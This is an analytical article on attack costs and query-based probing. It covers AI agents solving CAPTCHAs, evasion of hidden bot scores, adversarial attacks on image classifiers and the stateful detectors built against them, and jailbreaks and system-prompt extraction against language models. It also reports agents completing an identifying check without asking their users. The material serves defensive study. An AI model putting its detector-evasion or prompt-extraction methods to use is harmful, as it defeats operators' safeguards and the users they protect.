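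A year later, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) compared a program with a person on live image puzzles. The program needed slightly fewer rounds than the person, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Earlier programs had solved 68–71% of such puzzles. The result shows that a website could no longer tell the program and the person apart by the number of rounds they needed. It does not prove that the two were equally good, because the website mostly gave the program different types of puzzle from those it gave the person.

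### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

All of these programs were built or trained for the purpose. General-purpose AI models can read the instructions on an unfamiliar puzzle and try to follow them. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models released in 2025 on 18 types of puzzle. The best models solved about 60% on the first try. On the 11 types that were easiest for the models, three tries raised a strong model's success rate above 80%, according to the same formula for independent tries that applies to jailbreaks. Average success stayed below 20% on six types, which required exact positions, careful counting or clicks in the right order. In one puzzle about adding up dice, a model described the rules correctly but answered 92 instead of 69.

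Wang and colleagues put the cost per solved puzzle at under ten cents for the easier types. At ten cents each, a thousand solved puzzles would cost $100, far more than human solvers charged in 2010. A model therefore does not lower an attacker's costs until it can solve a puzzle for a fraction of a cent. They also changed an easy animal puzzle to require counting and exact positions, and the success rate fell from over 95% to zero. Such a redesign may not work for long, because models are improving quickly.

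*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 as agents that had to click and drag on a simulated web page. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles across ten types, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%. All three read distorted text perfectly. On harder versions of five of the types, Claude's rate fell to 62%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are probably a minimum for today's agents.

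The same experiment shows why a defender might check how a puzzle was solved as well as the answer. When Song and colleagues also checked whether the clicks and drags matched how a person would solve the puzzle, Claude's success on eight types of puzzle fell from 88% to 24%. Gemini did best under these checks, with 45%. The researchers wrote the checks themselves, so the drop doesn't measure any website's real defense, and an agent could presumably learn to move more like a person.

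Attackers can still buy solutions. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial services, some of which appear to rely on software and others on people or real browsers. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5 per thousand solutions, and the cheapest now costs a tenth of what it did in 2010. The services passed all 100 trials on every kind of visible check they supported, except for a difficult set of image puzzles. Only two services accepted those puzzles, and one solved them every time while the other succeeded 58% of the time.

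### Scoring visitors without a puzzle

Many websites have replaced the puzzle with a score that visitors never see. Ousat and colleagues examined the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one of four common defenses on 35,786 of them. Of those sites, 67% used a hidden score. The researchers attribute the change largely to puzzles driving customers away.

The defense calculates a score from information it collects in the background while someone uses the page. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes how such systems check the browser's characteristics and the visitor's behavior for signs of automation, then estimate the likelihood that a program sent the request. The most common system gives the website a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the usual pass mark. The website can then let the visitor in, ask for further proof or refuse entry.

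An attacker can see what a puzzle requires and send a copy to someone else to solve, but a silent score gives them no task to send. They may learn only whether the login worked, not which signals counted against it. The same seven paid solving services that did so well on visible checks passed the silent score only 23% of the time on average. Three of them never passed, and the best passed 63% of the time. Ousat and colleagues think this is because a solution produced on someone else's machine carries little of the history the score depends on.

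Hiding the score also matters, because attackers can use it as feedback. Ousat and colleagues cite earlier researchers who used the score to train a program over months of real interaction and eventually evaded the system up to 99.6% of the time. But hiding the score also makes independent testing harder. Researchers can collect thousands of old puzzles and try them on every new model, but they can test a hidden score only against the live system. Ousat and colleagues therefore had just 20 trials for each combination of agent, browser and defense.

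In those trials, the score favored browsers and accounts with a long history. The researchers kept the same AI agent and changed only the browser and account it used. With a private browsing window or a newly created account, the score rejected two different agents in all 20 trials. With a long-used account and its browsing history, each agent got through in at least 18. Once an agent had such an account, the score added no measurable cost to each further attempt. An attacker's main expense therefore becomes obtaining a trusted identity, as it does with sender reputation in email. Twenty trials cannot show how long an account would keep its good standing if used for thousands of suspicious requests, so the cost of large-scale abuse remains uncertain.

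### What honest visitors pay

A score that rewards a long history puts people who browse privately, delete cookies or prefer not to open an account at a disadvantage, because the company has recorded less evidence in their favor. Ousat and colleagues tested only programs, so they do not report how many honest visitors the scores turn away. The older study by Searles and colleagues gives some indication. The checkbox, which also judges visitors in the background, gave 15–29% of their participants an image puzzle as well. They also mention anecdotal reports that people using Tor, a browser that hides network addresses, get more and harder puzzles.

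Puzzles also burden legitimate users, some more than others. Von Ahn and colleagues had already warned that a test's difficulty could depend on a person's language or disabilities. People who cannot see the images are usually asked to type out a distorted recording instead, and in two earlier studies that Searles and colleagues review, people got only 31–43% of these right. Solving time also rose by an average of 0.09 seconds with each additional year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

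Some visitors leave rather than solve a CAPTCHA. Of 574 people who started a second experiment by Searles and colleagues, 174 gave up before the end, even though they were being paid. Each faced up to ten puzzles, so a website that shows only one should lose fewer people. But participants who met the puzzles while filling in account forms, as real customers do, were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up just to solve puzzles. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 real users, found that solving times also differed between people creating an account and people recovering a password.

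Silent scores spare most visitors from solving puzzles, which is an improvement for people who struggle with puzzles but have good scores. They can be worse for people with low scores, who may see only a login that doesn't work, whereas someone who fails a puzzle knows what went wrong and can try another. Safeguards that act on an AI model's answers without telling the user create the same problem.

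Honest customers now also send AI agents to act for them, so whether a visitor is a person or a program, which CAPTCHAs were designed to test, has become a poor guide to whether the visitor means harm. *CAPTA* (2026) describes a check that looks like a CAPTCHA but identifies which model is behind an agent. When the researchers built it into a weather service that the agents could use, all 28 combinations of agent and model completed the check without asking their users.

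### What a tenth of a cent deters

Suppose a website requires a solved puzzle before every attempt, and solutions cost $1 per thousand, or $0.001 each. One abuser posts advertising links under little-read blog articles and earns $0.0001 per attempt. Another opens accounts to collect a $1 sign-up bonus. If they have no other costs, they make the following from a thousand attempts.

| | Comment spam | Bonus fraud |
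|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Cost of solutions | $1 | $1 |
| Profit or loss | −$0.90 | $999 |

The puzzle makes comment spam unprofitable but costs the fraudster only 0.1% of earnings. To stop the fraud by price alone, the website would need puzzles that cost $1,000 per thousand to solve. Delaying the bonus or asking for a payment card would work better.

The result changes if one solution is good for several attempts. If c is the price of a solution, v the value of an attempt and n the number of attempts that a solution allows, abuse pays when

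n × v > c

For the comment spammer, c / v is 10. If the website requires a puzzle only at sign-up, the spammer starts to profit with the eleventh comment. The website can prevent this by requiring another puzzle every few comments or by closing spam accounts before the eleventh comment.

The price can also fall. At $0.10 per thousand, the lowest price that Ousat and colleagues found, the comment spammer breaks even when every attempt requires a solved puzzle. The service that charged this price did not handle the hardest image puzzles, and the two that did charged $1.80 to $2.99 per thousand. Switching to those puzzles would make comment spam clearly unprofitable again, but the bonus fraudster would still keep more than 99% of the money.

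CAPTCHAs cost honest visitors more than they cost either abuser. If a puzzle takes 20 seconds and a visitor's time is worth $10 an hour, solving it costs the visitor about 5.6 cents, or 56 times what an attacker pays for a solution. The attacker can buy the cheapest labor available, while visitors have to solve the puzzle themselves. Making puzzles harder may therefore cost a website's customers more than it costs abusers.

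A charge of $0.001 per attempt deters abuse that depends on huge numbers of nearly worthless attempts, such as comment spam and stuffing unimportant polls. It does little against abuse in which a single success is worth many dollars, such as fraud or the theft of valuable accounts. If a chatbot required a solved puzzle before every query, an attacker who needed 100 tries to find a jailbreak would pay an extra ten cents. Someone copying the model with a million queries would pay an extra $1,000, which might discourage a student but not a company.

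## Image classifiers and the detection of repeated probing

In 2019 a thousand queries to Google's image-recognition service cost $1.50, about what some services charge to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports this price and uses it to calculate what an attack would cost. Services like Google's label pictures for other companies' software, and social networks use similar models to filter out prohibited images. Researchers who attack these classifiers usually report how many queries they needed, so their papers show how the cost of an attack has changed over time.

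Most attackers who probe image classifiers try to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person hardly notices but that cause the model to get them wrong. For example, a classifier may label an altered photograph of a cat "dog", even though it still looks like a cat to a person.

### Three levels of feedback

For the cat photograph, a service might return a score for every possible label (cat 91%, fox 5%, dog 2% and so on), the top label with its score (cat 91%), or only the top label (cat). With full scores, an attacker who wants the answer "dog" can see whether a small change to the image moved "dog" from 2% to 3%. With only the top label and its score, the attacker can see "cat" fall to 90% but not which label is gaining. With only the top label, the attacker gets the same answer after nearly every small change.

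*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that commercial vision services often return scores for the few most likely labels. Attacks that use labels alone are generally less efficient, but withholding scores also makes the service less useful to honest customers. For example, a company that sends uncertain classifications to a human reviewer needs the scores to identify them.

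An operator can also keep returning scores but falsify them slightly. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, 2022) describes a way to adjust scores so that they mislead an attacker without making the classifier less accurate. After an attack of 2,500 queries, a classifier with this protection still got 80.59% of small test images right, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defense. But the labels stay the same, so an attacker who uses only labels should learn as much as before.

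### How the number of queries fell

The Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack, was published at the end of 2017 and needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find small image changes that fool a classifier. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The most efficient attack they tested, RayS, needed a median of 328 queries. At Google's 2019 price, 100,000 queries cost $150 and 328 cost about 50 cents.

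Part of that fall comes from easier tests. The Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but a median of 4,555 in Debenedetti and colleagues'. The researchers used different images, allowed different amounts of change, and did not all require a particular wrong label. Comparisons on the same classifier are more reliable. When Debenedetti and colleagues limited the total change to the image, a later attack called HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries, and the Boundary Attack needed 2.6 times as many. When they limited how much any single pixel could change, HopSkipJump needed 11 times as many queries as RayS.

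Withholding scores made attacks more expensive but did not stop them. Chen and colleagues ran two label-only attacks, and both eventually succeeded every time. The slower one averaged 325,200 queries, which would have cost about $490.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

An attacker who sends thousands of variations on one picture leaves an obvious pattern. Chen and colleagues built a stateful detector to find it. The detector works in three steps:

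1. It stores a fingerprint of each query. A neural network reduces the image to 256 numbers, chosen so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers. Keeping these instead of the picture saves space and reduces the risk to customers' privacy.
2. It compares each new query with earlier ones from the same account, and averages the distance to the 50 most similar.
3. If that average is below a threshold, it flags the query. The operator then closes the account, either at once or after a random delay that keeps the attacker from knowing which query gave the attack away.

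The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images arriving in random order. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the faster one triggered 288 detections and the slower one 6,377. Both triggered one detection every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries before it can act. An attacker who lost an account at each detection would need 288 accounts to produce one altered picture with the faster attack.

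Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by disguising the queries. The best disguise succeeded 76% of the time but still set off 97 detections. They also considered a hypothetical attacker who knew when each detection was coming and sent enough harmless queries to push the suspicious ones out of the detector's memory. If the detector stored the last 10,000 queries, this would raise the price of one altered picture from about $20 to about $1,500. If it stored every query for 100 hours, an attacker who waited out each detection would need more than a year. Storing that much history would cost the operator at most 14 cents a month per user.

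The detector cannot help against an attacker who prepares the altered picture on their own model and sends it once. To defend against this, Chen and colleagues also trained the classifier on altered pictures. This cut the success rate of the two main ready-made attacks from 59–74% to 14–16%, but nearly doubled the error rate on ordinary pictures, from 7.8% to 14.6%. Detection also doesn't matter to an attacker who would accept any mistake, because a classifier that is right 92% of the time gets about one ordinary picture in 13 wrong.

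### Detection across accounts

A detector that monitors each account separately becomes less effective as attacks need fewer queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an attack needed 328 queries and the attacker changed accounts after each detection. The detector of Chen and colleagues rejected six queries, and the classifier answered the other 322. Six accounts are much easier to obtain than 288, and an attacker who sent fewer than 50 queries from each account would avoid detection.

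The earlier detector was too slow for the obvious remedy, which is to compare each query with every past query to the service. With a million small images stored, this would have added 240 times the classifier's normal response time to each query, and Facebook alone was checking about 300 million images a day.

Li and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, makes the comparison with much less computation. It first rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear. It then cuts the image into many short overlapping strips and turns each strip into a number with a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. It keeps a small set of these numbers, 50 by default, as the image's fingerprint. Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares enough numbers with any earlier one, from any account. Nearly identical images share most of their numbers, while unrelated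 images share almost none. The hash includes a secret random value, so outsiders cannot work out the fingerprints.

Blacklight detected all eight attacks that Li and colleagues tried. It caught seven of them within two to nine queries, and the Boundary Attack within 50 on average. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in those seven attacks. When the service rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded, even if the attacker kept changing accounts.

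In the first version of their paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) preferred rejecting suspicious queries to banning accounts, because a wrongly flagged customer loses one answer instead of an account. They also considered sending attackers misleading answers, but this would take more computing and record-keeping, and the service might give a real attacker a correct answer. Rejection works only if the detector catches nearly every attack query, since each one that gets through gives the attacker information.

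### Cameras that look like attackers

Blacklight relies on honest customers rarely sending nearly identical pictures, but a security camera does so all day. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested this by mixing attack queries with 7,000 harmless images, including 2,000 security camera stills. The table gives averages over five attacks, first for small images and then for larger ones.

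| Detector | Attack queries flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% / 91% | 31% / 42% |
| Blacklight, adjusted for accuracy | 67% / 54% | 0% / 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% / 100% | 0% / 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false positives were camera stills. Adjusting its settings removed them, but then it missed a third of the attack queries on small images and nearly half on larger ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) treat this trade-off as fundamental to detectors that look for similar queries. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, they derive upper limits on how much a general class of these detectors can detect.

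Lee and colleagues designed a detector to avoid false alarms on camera footage by also checking the classifier's scores. An attacker chooses each query in light of the last answer, so the scores tend to drift over the course of an attack, whereas scores for successive camera frames should vary without a trend. When the detector finds at least 15 similar queries, it checks their scores for a trend before flagging them. The operator can do this even if customers see only labels, because the classifier still calculates the scores internally. In a separate test on 100 sequences of camera stills at each of two image sizes, Blacklight flagged all 100 at the smaller size and 96 at the larger, while the new detector flagged none.

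Because it collects more evidence, the new detector identified attacks later than Blacklight did. It took an average of 20 queries or fewer on small images and 45 or fewer on larger ones, which is still early in an attack that needs thousands. Camera stills made up 29% of the harmless images in the main test, so a service with few customers who submit them should see fewer false positives from either detector. The new detector may still flag some harmless sequences, such as stills from a camera filming a slow sunset, which could produce a steady drift in scores.

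Attackers who adapt to a particular detector have sometimes evaded it. In tests on 20 larger images, two such attacks beat Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time, but neither beat the similarity check of Lee and colleagues within 50,000 queries.

### Counting flagged queries separately

Most of these papers treat every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for any system meant to keep out bad content. Someone trying to get a prohibited picture past a social network's filter can upload holiday photographs all day, but each picture that the filter recognizes as prohibited may lead to a warning, a slowdown or a ban. They propose this measure instead:

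cost = (all queries × basic price) + (flagged queries × extra price of a flag)

Existing attacks do badly when measured by flagged queries, because half or more of their queries get flagged. The ranking of attacks also changes. The Boundary Attack makes a median of 4,555 queries in total, less than half the 9,731 made by an attack called OPT. But the classifier flagged 84% of the Boundary Attack's queries and only 51% of OPT's, so the gap in flagged queries is much smaller, 3,843 against 4,975. Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned several attacks to make fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones. The new version of OPT made fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump, although HopSkipJump made fewer queries in total. They also got past a commercial filter for sexual images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original RayS attack needed.

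Avoiding flags can be expensive. The redesigned version of HopSkipJump made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries than the original, but 350 to 1,400 times as many harmless ones. The original attack makes 1,752 queries, of which 953 get flagged. If the redesigned attack achieved the best figure in both ranges, it would make about 280,000 queries, of which about 530 would get flagged. At Google's 2019 price of $0.0015 per query, the original would cost about $2.63 and the redesigned version about $420.

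| Extra price of a flag | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $12 | $426 |
| $1 | $956 | $950 |
| $10 | $9,533 | $5,714 |

The redesigned attack is worthwhile only if a flag costs the attacker about a dollar or more. If the attacker loses one account per flag and accounts sell for $8 per thousand, as Google accounts once did, the attacker has no reason to avoid flags. If accounts are expensive, the attacker may switch to sending hundreds of thousands of harmless queries, and a rate limit becomes useful. Google's limit in 2019 was 1,800 queries a minute, which would allow 280,000 queries in under three hours. A limit of 1,000 a day would extend that to about nine months. But Facebook let people upload 1,000 pictures per album, so a limit that low would also stop some people from sharing their photographs.

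*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that Debenedetti and colleagues overcorrected by neglecting the cost of harmless queries. Some of their attacks made millions of harmless queries for every hundred flagged ones. The paper instead lets the cost ratio vary, from the older attacks' setting, where a flagged query costs the same as any other, to that of the redesigned attacks, where only flagged queries matter. Debenedetti and colleagues had themselves recommended reporting both counts, so that anyone can apply the costs of a particular service. That seems the most useful practice, since an operator can quickly change the cost of a flag by changing the requirements for opening an account.

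Attacks that need few queries can also have other weaknesses. Panebianco and colleagues compared four attacks that use a classifier's scores, testing them on a classifier they ran themselves rather than on a live service. The Square Attack was one of the two that needed the fewest queries, but a detector that examined single images caught 91% of its altered pictures, compared with 26% for a slower attack called SimBA. After ordinary image compression, which many websites apply to every upload, only 1–19% of the altered pictures, depending on the attack, kept nearly all of their effect. A website that compresses pictures to save space may therefore get some protection without requiring anything more of its users.

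### From pictures to conversations

Similarity is harder to measure in language, because two questions can have the same aim but share few words. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, applied stateful detection to attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. An attacker may ask about the chatbot's guidelines, then about their exact wording, and piece the instructions together from answers that each seem harmless.

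AdvGuard first checks each query alone and blocks obvious attacks. It then converts the remaining queries into numbers that represent their meaning and links each one to the most similar earlier query in the session, if the two are similar enough. An attack tends to produce a large group of closely linked queries, but so does a customer who asks for ten revisions of the same letter. AdvGuard therefore uses a small neural network to examine how the queries in a group are linked before it blocks the session. In one set of real conversations, this step cut false positives from 6.7% to 3.2%.

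In tests with one attack query for every nine harmless ones, AdvGuard caught 91–100% of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. Two attacks that adapt to the chatbot's answers recovered its hidden instructions word for word 73–95% of the time without AdvGuard and at most 1% of the time with it. The chatbots were four small open models, none newer than 2024. However, AdvGuard looks only at the questions, so the choice of model should matter less than for a defense that relies on the answers.

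At a false-positive rate of 3.4%, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would wrongly flag 34,000 of them. The rate was below 1% in most of the tests, but even that could interrupt thousands of customers.

Nayan and colleagues also report a time to detect, the number of queries that arrive before the defense acts. Unlike a detection rate, it shows how much an attacker can learn before being stopped. They set it at 10, but the count starts only once a group contains 30 related queries, so the session check needs roughly 40. Elsewhere in the paper, the same term means the interval between checks. Until the session check acts, AdvGuard depends on its check of single queries, which caught more than 95% of attack queries in one set of tests but only 69% in another.

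A detector that acts after 40 queries can stop an image attack that takes thousands before the attacker has gained much, but it acts too late to protect a chatbot that reveals its instructions after five well-chosen questions. Nayan and colleagues also assume that all the queries come from one session, which leaves out attackers who divide their questions among several accounts. Blacklight can compare pictures across all customers because unrelated customers seldom send the same one, but thousands of them may ask a chatbot nearly the same question on the same day.

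## How much a refusal gives away

How quickly a detector must act depends on how much an attacker learns from each response. A service can return as little as a yes or a no, but cryptographers have known since 1998 that an attacker with enough tries may need only those answers to undo strong encryption.

### An error message that broke encryption

In the 1990s, a browser opened a secure connection by encrypting a secret number with the server's public key. The server decrypted the number, checked its format and returned an error message if the format was wrong. In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker who had recorded another user's encrypted secret could recover it by sending the server altered versions and noting which ones it rejected. Each response revealed only whether the format was right,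 but in his tests 300,000 to 2 million responses were enough. He also reports that Hal Finney checked three real servers and found that two revealed whether the format was right. The third checked every part of the message and returned the same error for every fault.

Uniform errors became the standard remedy. The designers of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, told programmers that a server should continue with a random number if the secret had the wrong format, so that the connection would fail later in the same way whatever the cause. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, a list of corrections to internet standards, this closed the leak through error messages but opened one through timing. Bleichenbacher had foreseen that if a server rejects a badly formatted message immediately but checks the signature on a well-formatted one, the delay reveals that the format was correct.

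*Revisiting SSL/TLS Implementations* (Meyer, Somorovsky and colleagues, 2014) reports four new versions of the leak, three of them in timing differences of 1 to 23 microseconds. The researchers suspected that the remedy had caused one of these, because a server took slightly longer when it had to generate the random number. *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (Böck, Somorovsky and Young, 2018) describes a scan of popular websites that found the weakness in almost a third of the top 100, including Facebook and PayPal. Some servers leaked information by dropping the connection, some by leaving it hanging and some by sending an extra alert. A complete attack took tens of thousands of queries, and the researchers used such an attack to sign a message with the private key of Facebook's website.

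Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, broke several implementations by timing alone. In one, the attack relied on a difference of 0.6 microseconds in an operation that took 155. In another widely used library, the timing difference probably came from a line of code that only wrote to a debugging log.

| Source | What revealed the answer | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleichenbacher | Error message | 300,000–2 million | not reported |
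| Meyer and colleagues, Java | Error message | 177,000 | 12 hours |
| Meyer and colleagues, Java | Timing | 18,600 | 19.5 hours |
| Meyer and colleagues, Cavium chip | Timing | 7,371 | 41 hours |
| Kario, M2Crypto | Timing | 163,000 | about 9 hours |
| Kario, pyca/cryptography | Timing | 163,000 | under 4 hours |

The attack on the Cavium chip used the fewest queries but took the longest. The table counts each yes-or-no answer as one query, but to get one reliable answer from timing, an attacker has to repeat the measurement until random network delays average out.

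In July 2026 the internet's standards body gave up on the countermeasure. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) tells browsers and servers to stop using the vulnerable key exchange method, because the countermeasure is hard to program correctly and new variants of the attack appear every few years. Browsers and servers had better methods to use instead, but a chatbot's operator cannot stop answering strangers. A chatbot's responses also vary in wording and length as well as in timing.

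### Measuring what a response reveals

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a secret is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it, if the questions are chosen as well as possible. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. A lock code drawn from 10,000 equally likely codes has 13.3 bits, so someone who can halve the remaining possibilities with each question needs up to 14 questions. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a secret and a response, it is the secret's entropy before the attacker sees the response minus the average entropy that remains afterward.

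A response cannot reveal more, on average, than its own entropy. If a system either passes or refuses each query, and passes a share p of them, that limit is

h(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

The limit is highest, at one bit, when passes and refusals are equally likely. If only 1 try in 1,000 passes, a surprising pass carries about 10 bits but an expected refusal carries only 0.0014 bits, so the average is about 0.011 bits per try. The table shows the minimum number of queries an attacker would need to collect 10 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities.

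| Share of queries that pass | Most bits per query | Fewest queries for ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 22 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 124 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | about 6,800 |

A high refusal rate protects a system only if the attacker cannot find queries whose answers are harder to predict. In 2001 James Manger described an attack on the encryption format meant to replace the one vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's attack. Manger's attack takes little more than one query per bit of key length, or just over 1,000 for a 1,024-bit key, compared with roughly a million for Bleichenbacher's. Both attackers get only a yes or a no to each query, but Manger's needs fewer because he can choose queries for which the two answers are nearly equally likely, while most of Bleichenbacher's return a "no" that was almost certain in advance. Label-only attacks on image classifiers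 also save queries by testing images close to the boundary between two labels. Similarly, someone probing a chatbot would learn most from requests that it refuses about half the time.

The one-bit limit also assumes that all refusals look the same. A service that either answers or gives one of four reasons for refusing has five possible responses, which can reveal up to 2.3 bits. Differences in response time can reveal more. But giving reasons helps honest users, who would otherwise have to guess whether to reword a request or give up.

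### Seven models and four levels of disclosure

Some AI services return more than an answer or a refusal. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. A service can show these probabilities, as well as the reasoning that many models write before they answer. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measured how many queries attackers save when they can see this extra information.

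They tested three kinds of attack:

- system-prompt leakage, which tries to extract a developer's hidden instructions;
- jailbreaks;
- relearning, which tries to recover an article that the researchers had made the model forget.

The seven models were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, two versions of Llama 4 and three of OLMo 2. According to the paper, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were tested only with jailbreaks, and the other five with all three attacks. The attacker could make up to 2,000 queries and saw the answer alone, with token probabilities, with the reasoning, or with both. An attempt to recover text succeeded if the result scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the original. A jailbreak succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier classified the response as harmful.

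Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the reasoning needed a few dozen. Under a cap of 100 queries a day, an attacker who saw only answers would need about ten days, while one who also saw the reasoning could finish on the first day.

These are round numbers, and the paper is not consistent about them. In their conclusion, Kaneko and Baldwin say that the median jailbreak went from thousands of queries to tens, which is hard to reconcile with a cap of 2,000. Elsewhere they say that showing both extras reduces the number of queries by roughly a factor of ten. The classifier may also have counted responses as successes when they were harmful in tone but useless in practice, in which case a real attacker would need more tries. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ratios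 are probably a better guide to today's models than the counts are.

The researchers trained a small neural network to estimate how many bits of information each response carried about whether the attack had succeeded. They plotted the number of queries against the bits per query on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. A slope of −1 means that doubling the bits per query halves the number of queries, and a slope of 0 means that the two are unrelated.

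| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Slope, static attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

The adaptive attackers used two established methods, while the static attacker repeatedly reworded the request and needed far more queries. Kaneko and Baldwin call all seven adaptive slopes statistically indistinguishable from −1. One of the tests on DeepSeek-R1 did show a significant difference (p = 0.039), but the slope of −1.03 is so close to −1 that the difference hardly matters.

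When the models chose their words less randomly, they leaked less information and attacks took longer, but the slope stayed near −1. However, the least random settings were outside the range that commercial services normally use, and they make a model's writing less varied for all users.

### A minimum that is too high

Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a theorem. If I is the largest number of bits that a query can leak, and "error" is the attacker's chance of ending up wrong, they state that every attacker needs at least this many queries:

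N ≥ log2(1/error) / I

An operator could use such a minimum to set a rate limit, so the minimum needs to be correct. Suppose the secret is a yes or no, each equally likely, and a single response fully reveals it. Then I is 1 bit and one query is enough. But for an error of 1%, the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries, so the theorem is false as stated.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing. If someone guesses a yes-or-no secret with a certain error rate, the average uncertainty they have left is at most h(error), where h is the same function as before. A fair yes-or-no secret starts with one bit of entropy, so the queries have to supply at least the difference:

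N ≥ (1 − h(error)) / I

At 1% error, h is 0.08 and the minimum is 0.92 / I queries, which is consistent with needing one query when I is 1. The secret contains only one bit, so no attacker has to collect more than that. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly observe that the remaining uncertainty is less than log2(1/error), which is 6.6 bits here, but their conclusion that the queries must supply at least that many bits does not follow.

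The formula is more accurate when each response is only a weak hint. Suppose each response independently points to the right answer 60% of the time, which gives the attacker 0.029 bits of information. An attacker who chooses the majority answer needs about 130 responses to reduce the error rate to 1%, and about 340 to reduce it to 0.01%.

| Error | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Enough with a majority vote | Minimum claimed in the theorem |
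|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | about 130 | 229 |
| 0.01% | 35 | about 340 | 458 |

The claimed minimum grows at about the right rate but is too high. An operator who relied on it and allowed 200 queries would believe the secret safe from any attacker with a 1% error rate, even though about 130 queries are enough to find it.

For a secret of this kind, the formula gives a number of queries that is always enough. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* that log2(1/error) / d independent samples are enough for someone who weighs them optimally. Here d measures how much the responses differ depending on whether the secret is yes or no. If yes and no are equally likely and the attacker keeps asking the same question, d equals the number of bits per query.

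Other results confirm that the logarithm belongs in the formula for weak signals. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) explains that a similar measure, the Hellinger divergence, determines the number of samples needed, up to constant factors. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) gives this number as a logarithm of the error, divided by that divergence. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula therefore has the right order of growth for weak signals, but it is not a true minimum.

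An attacker's method matters as well as the number of bits. Richter and colleagues also consider an attacker who reduces each sample to a single vote, ignoring how strong the evidence was. The number of samples that guarantees success then grows with 1/d² instead of 1/d, so halving the information quadruples that number instead of doubling it. Token probabilities are valuable to attackers partly because they preserve the strength of the evidence.

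The simpler formula is also safer for long secrets. For a secret with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a different minimum, ((1 − error) × log2 K − 1) / I, which does follow from Fano's inequality under their assumptions. At 1% error, this minimum is higher than the one from the simpler formula once K exceeds about 210. A system prompt has far more possible values than that, so the simpler formula holds for it too. The simpler formula does not hold for jailbreaks, which the paper treats as a yes-or-no matter.

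None of this changes the query counts, which come from running the attacks. The fact that no attack in the experiments beat the claimed minimum doesn't show that the theorem is correct, because practical attacks waste much of the information they receive.

### Learning a secret and finding an input that works

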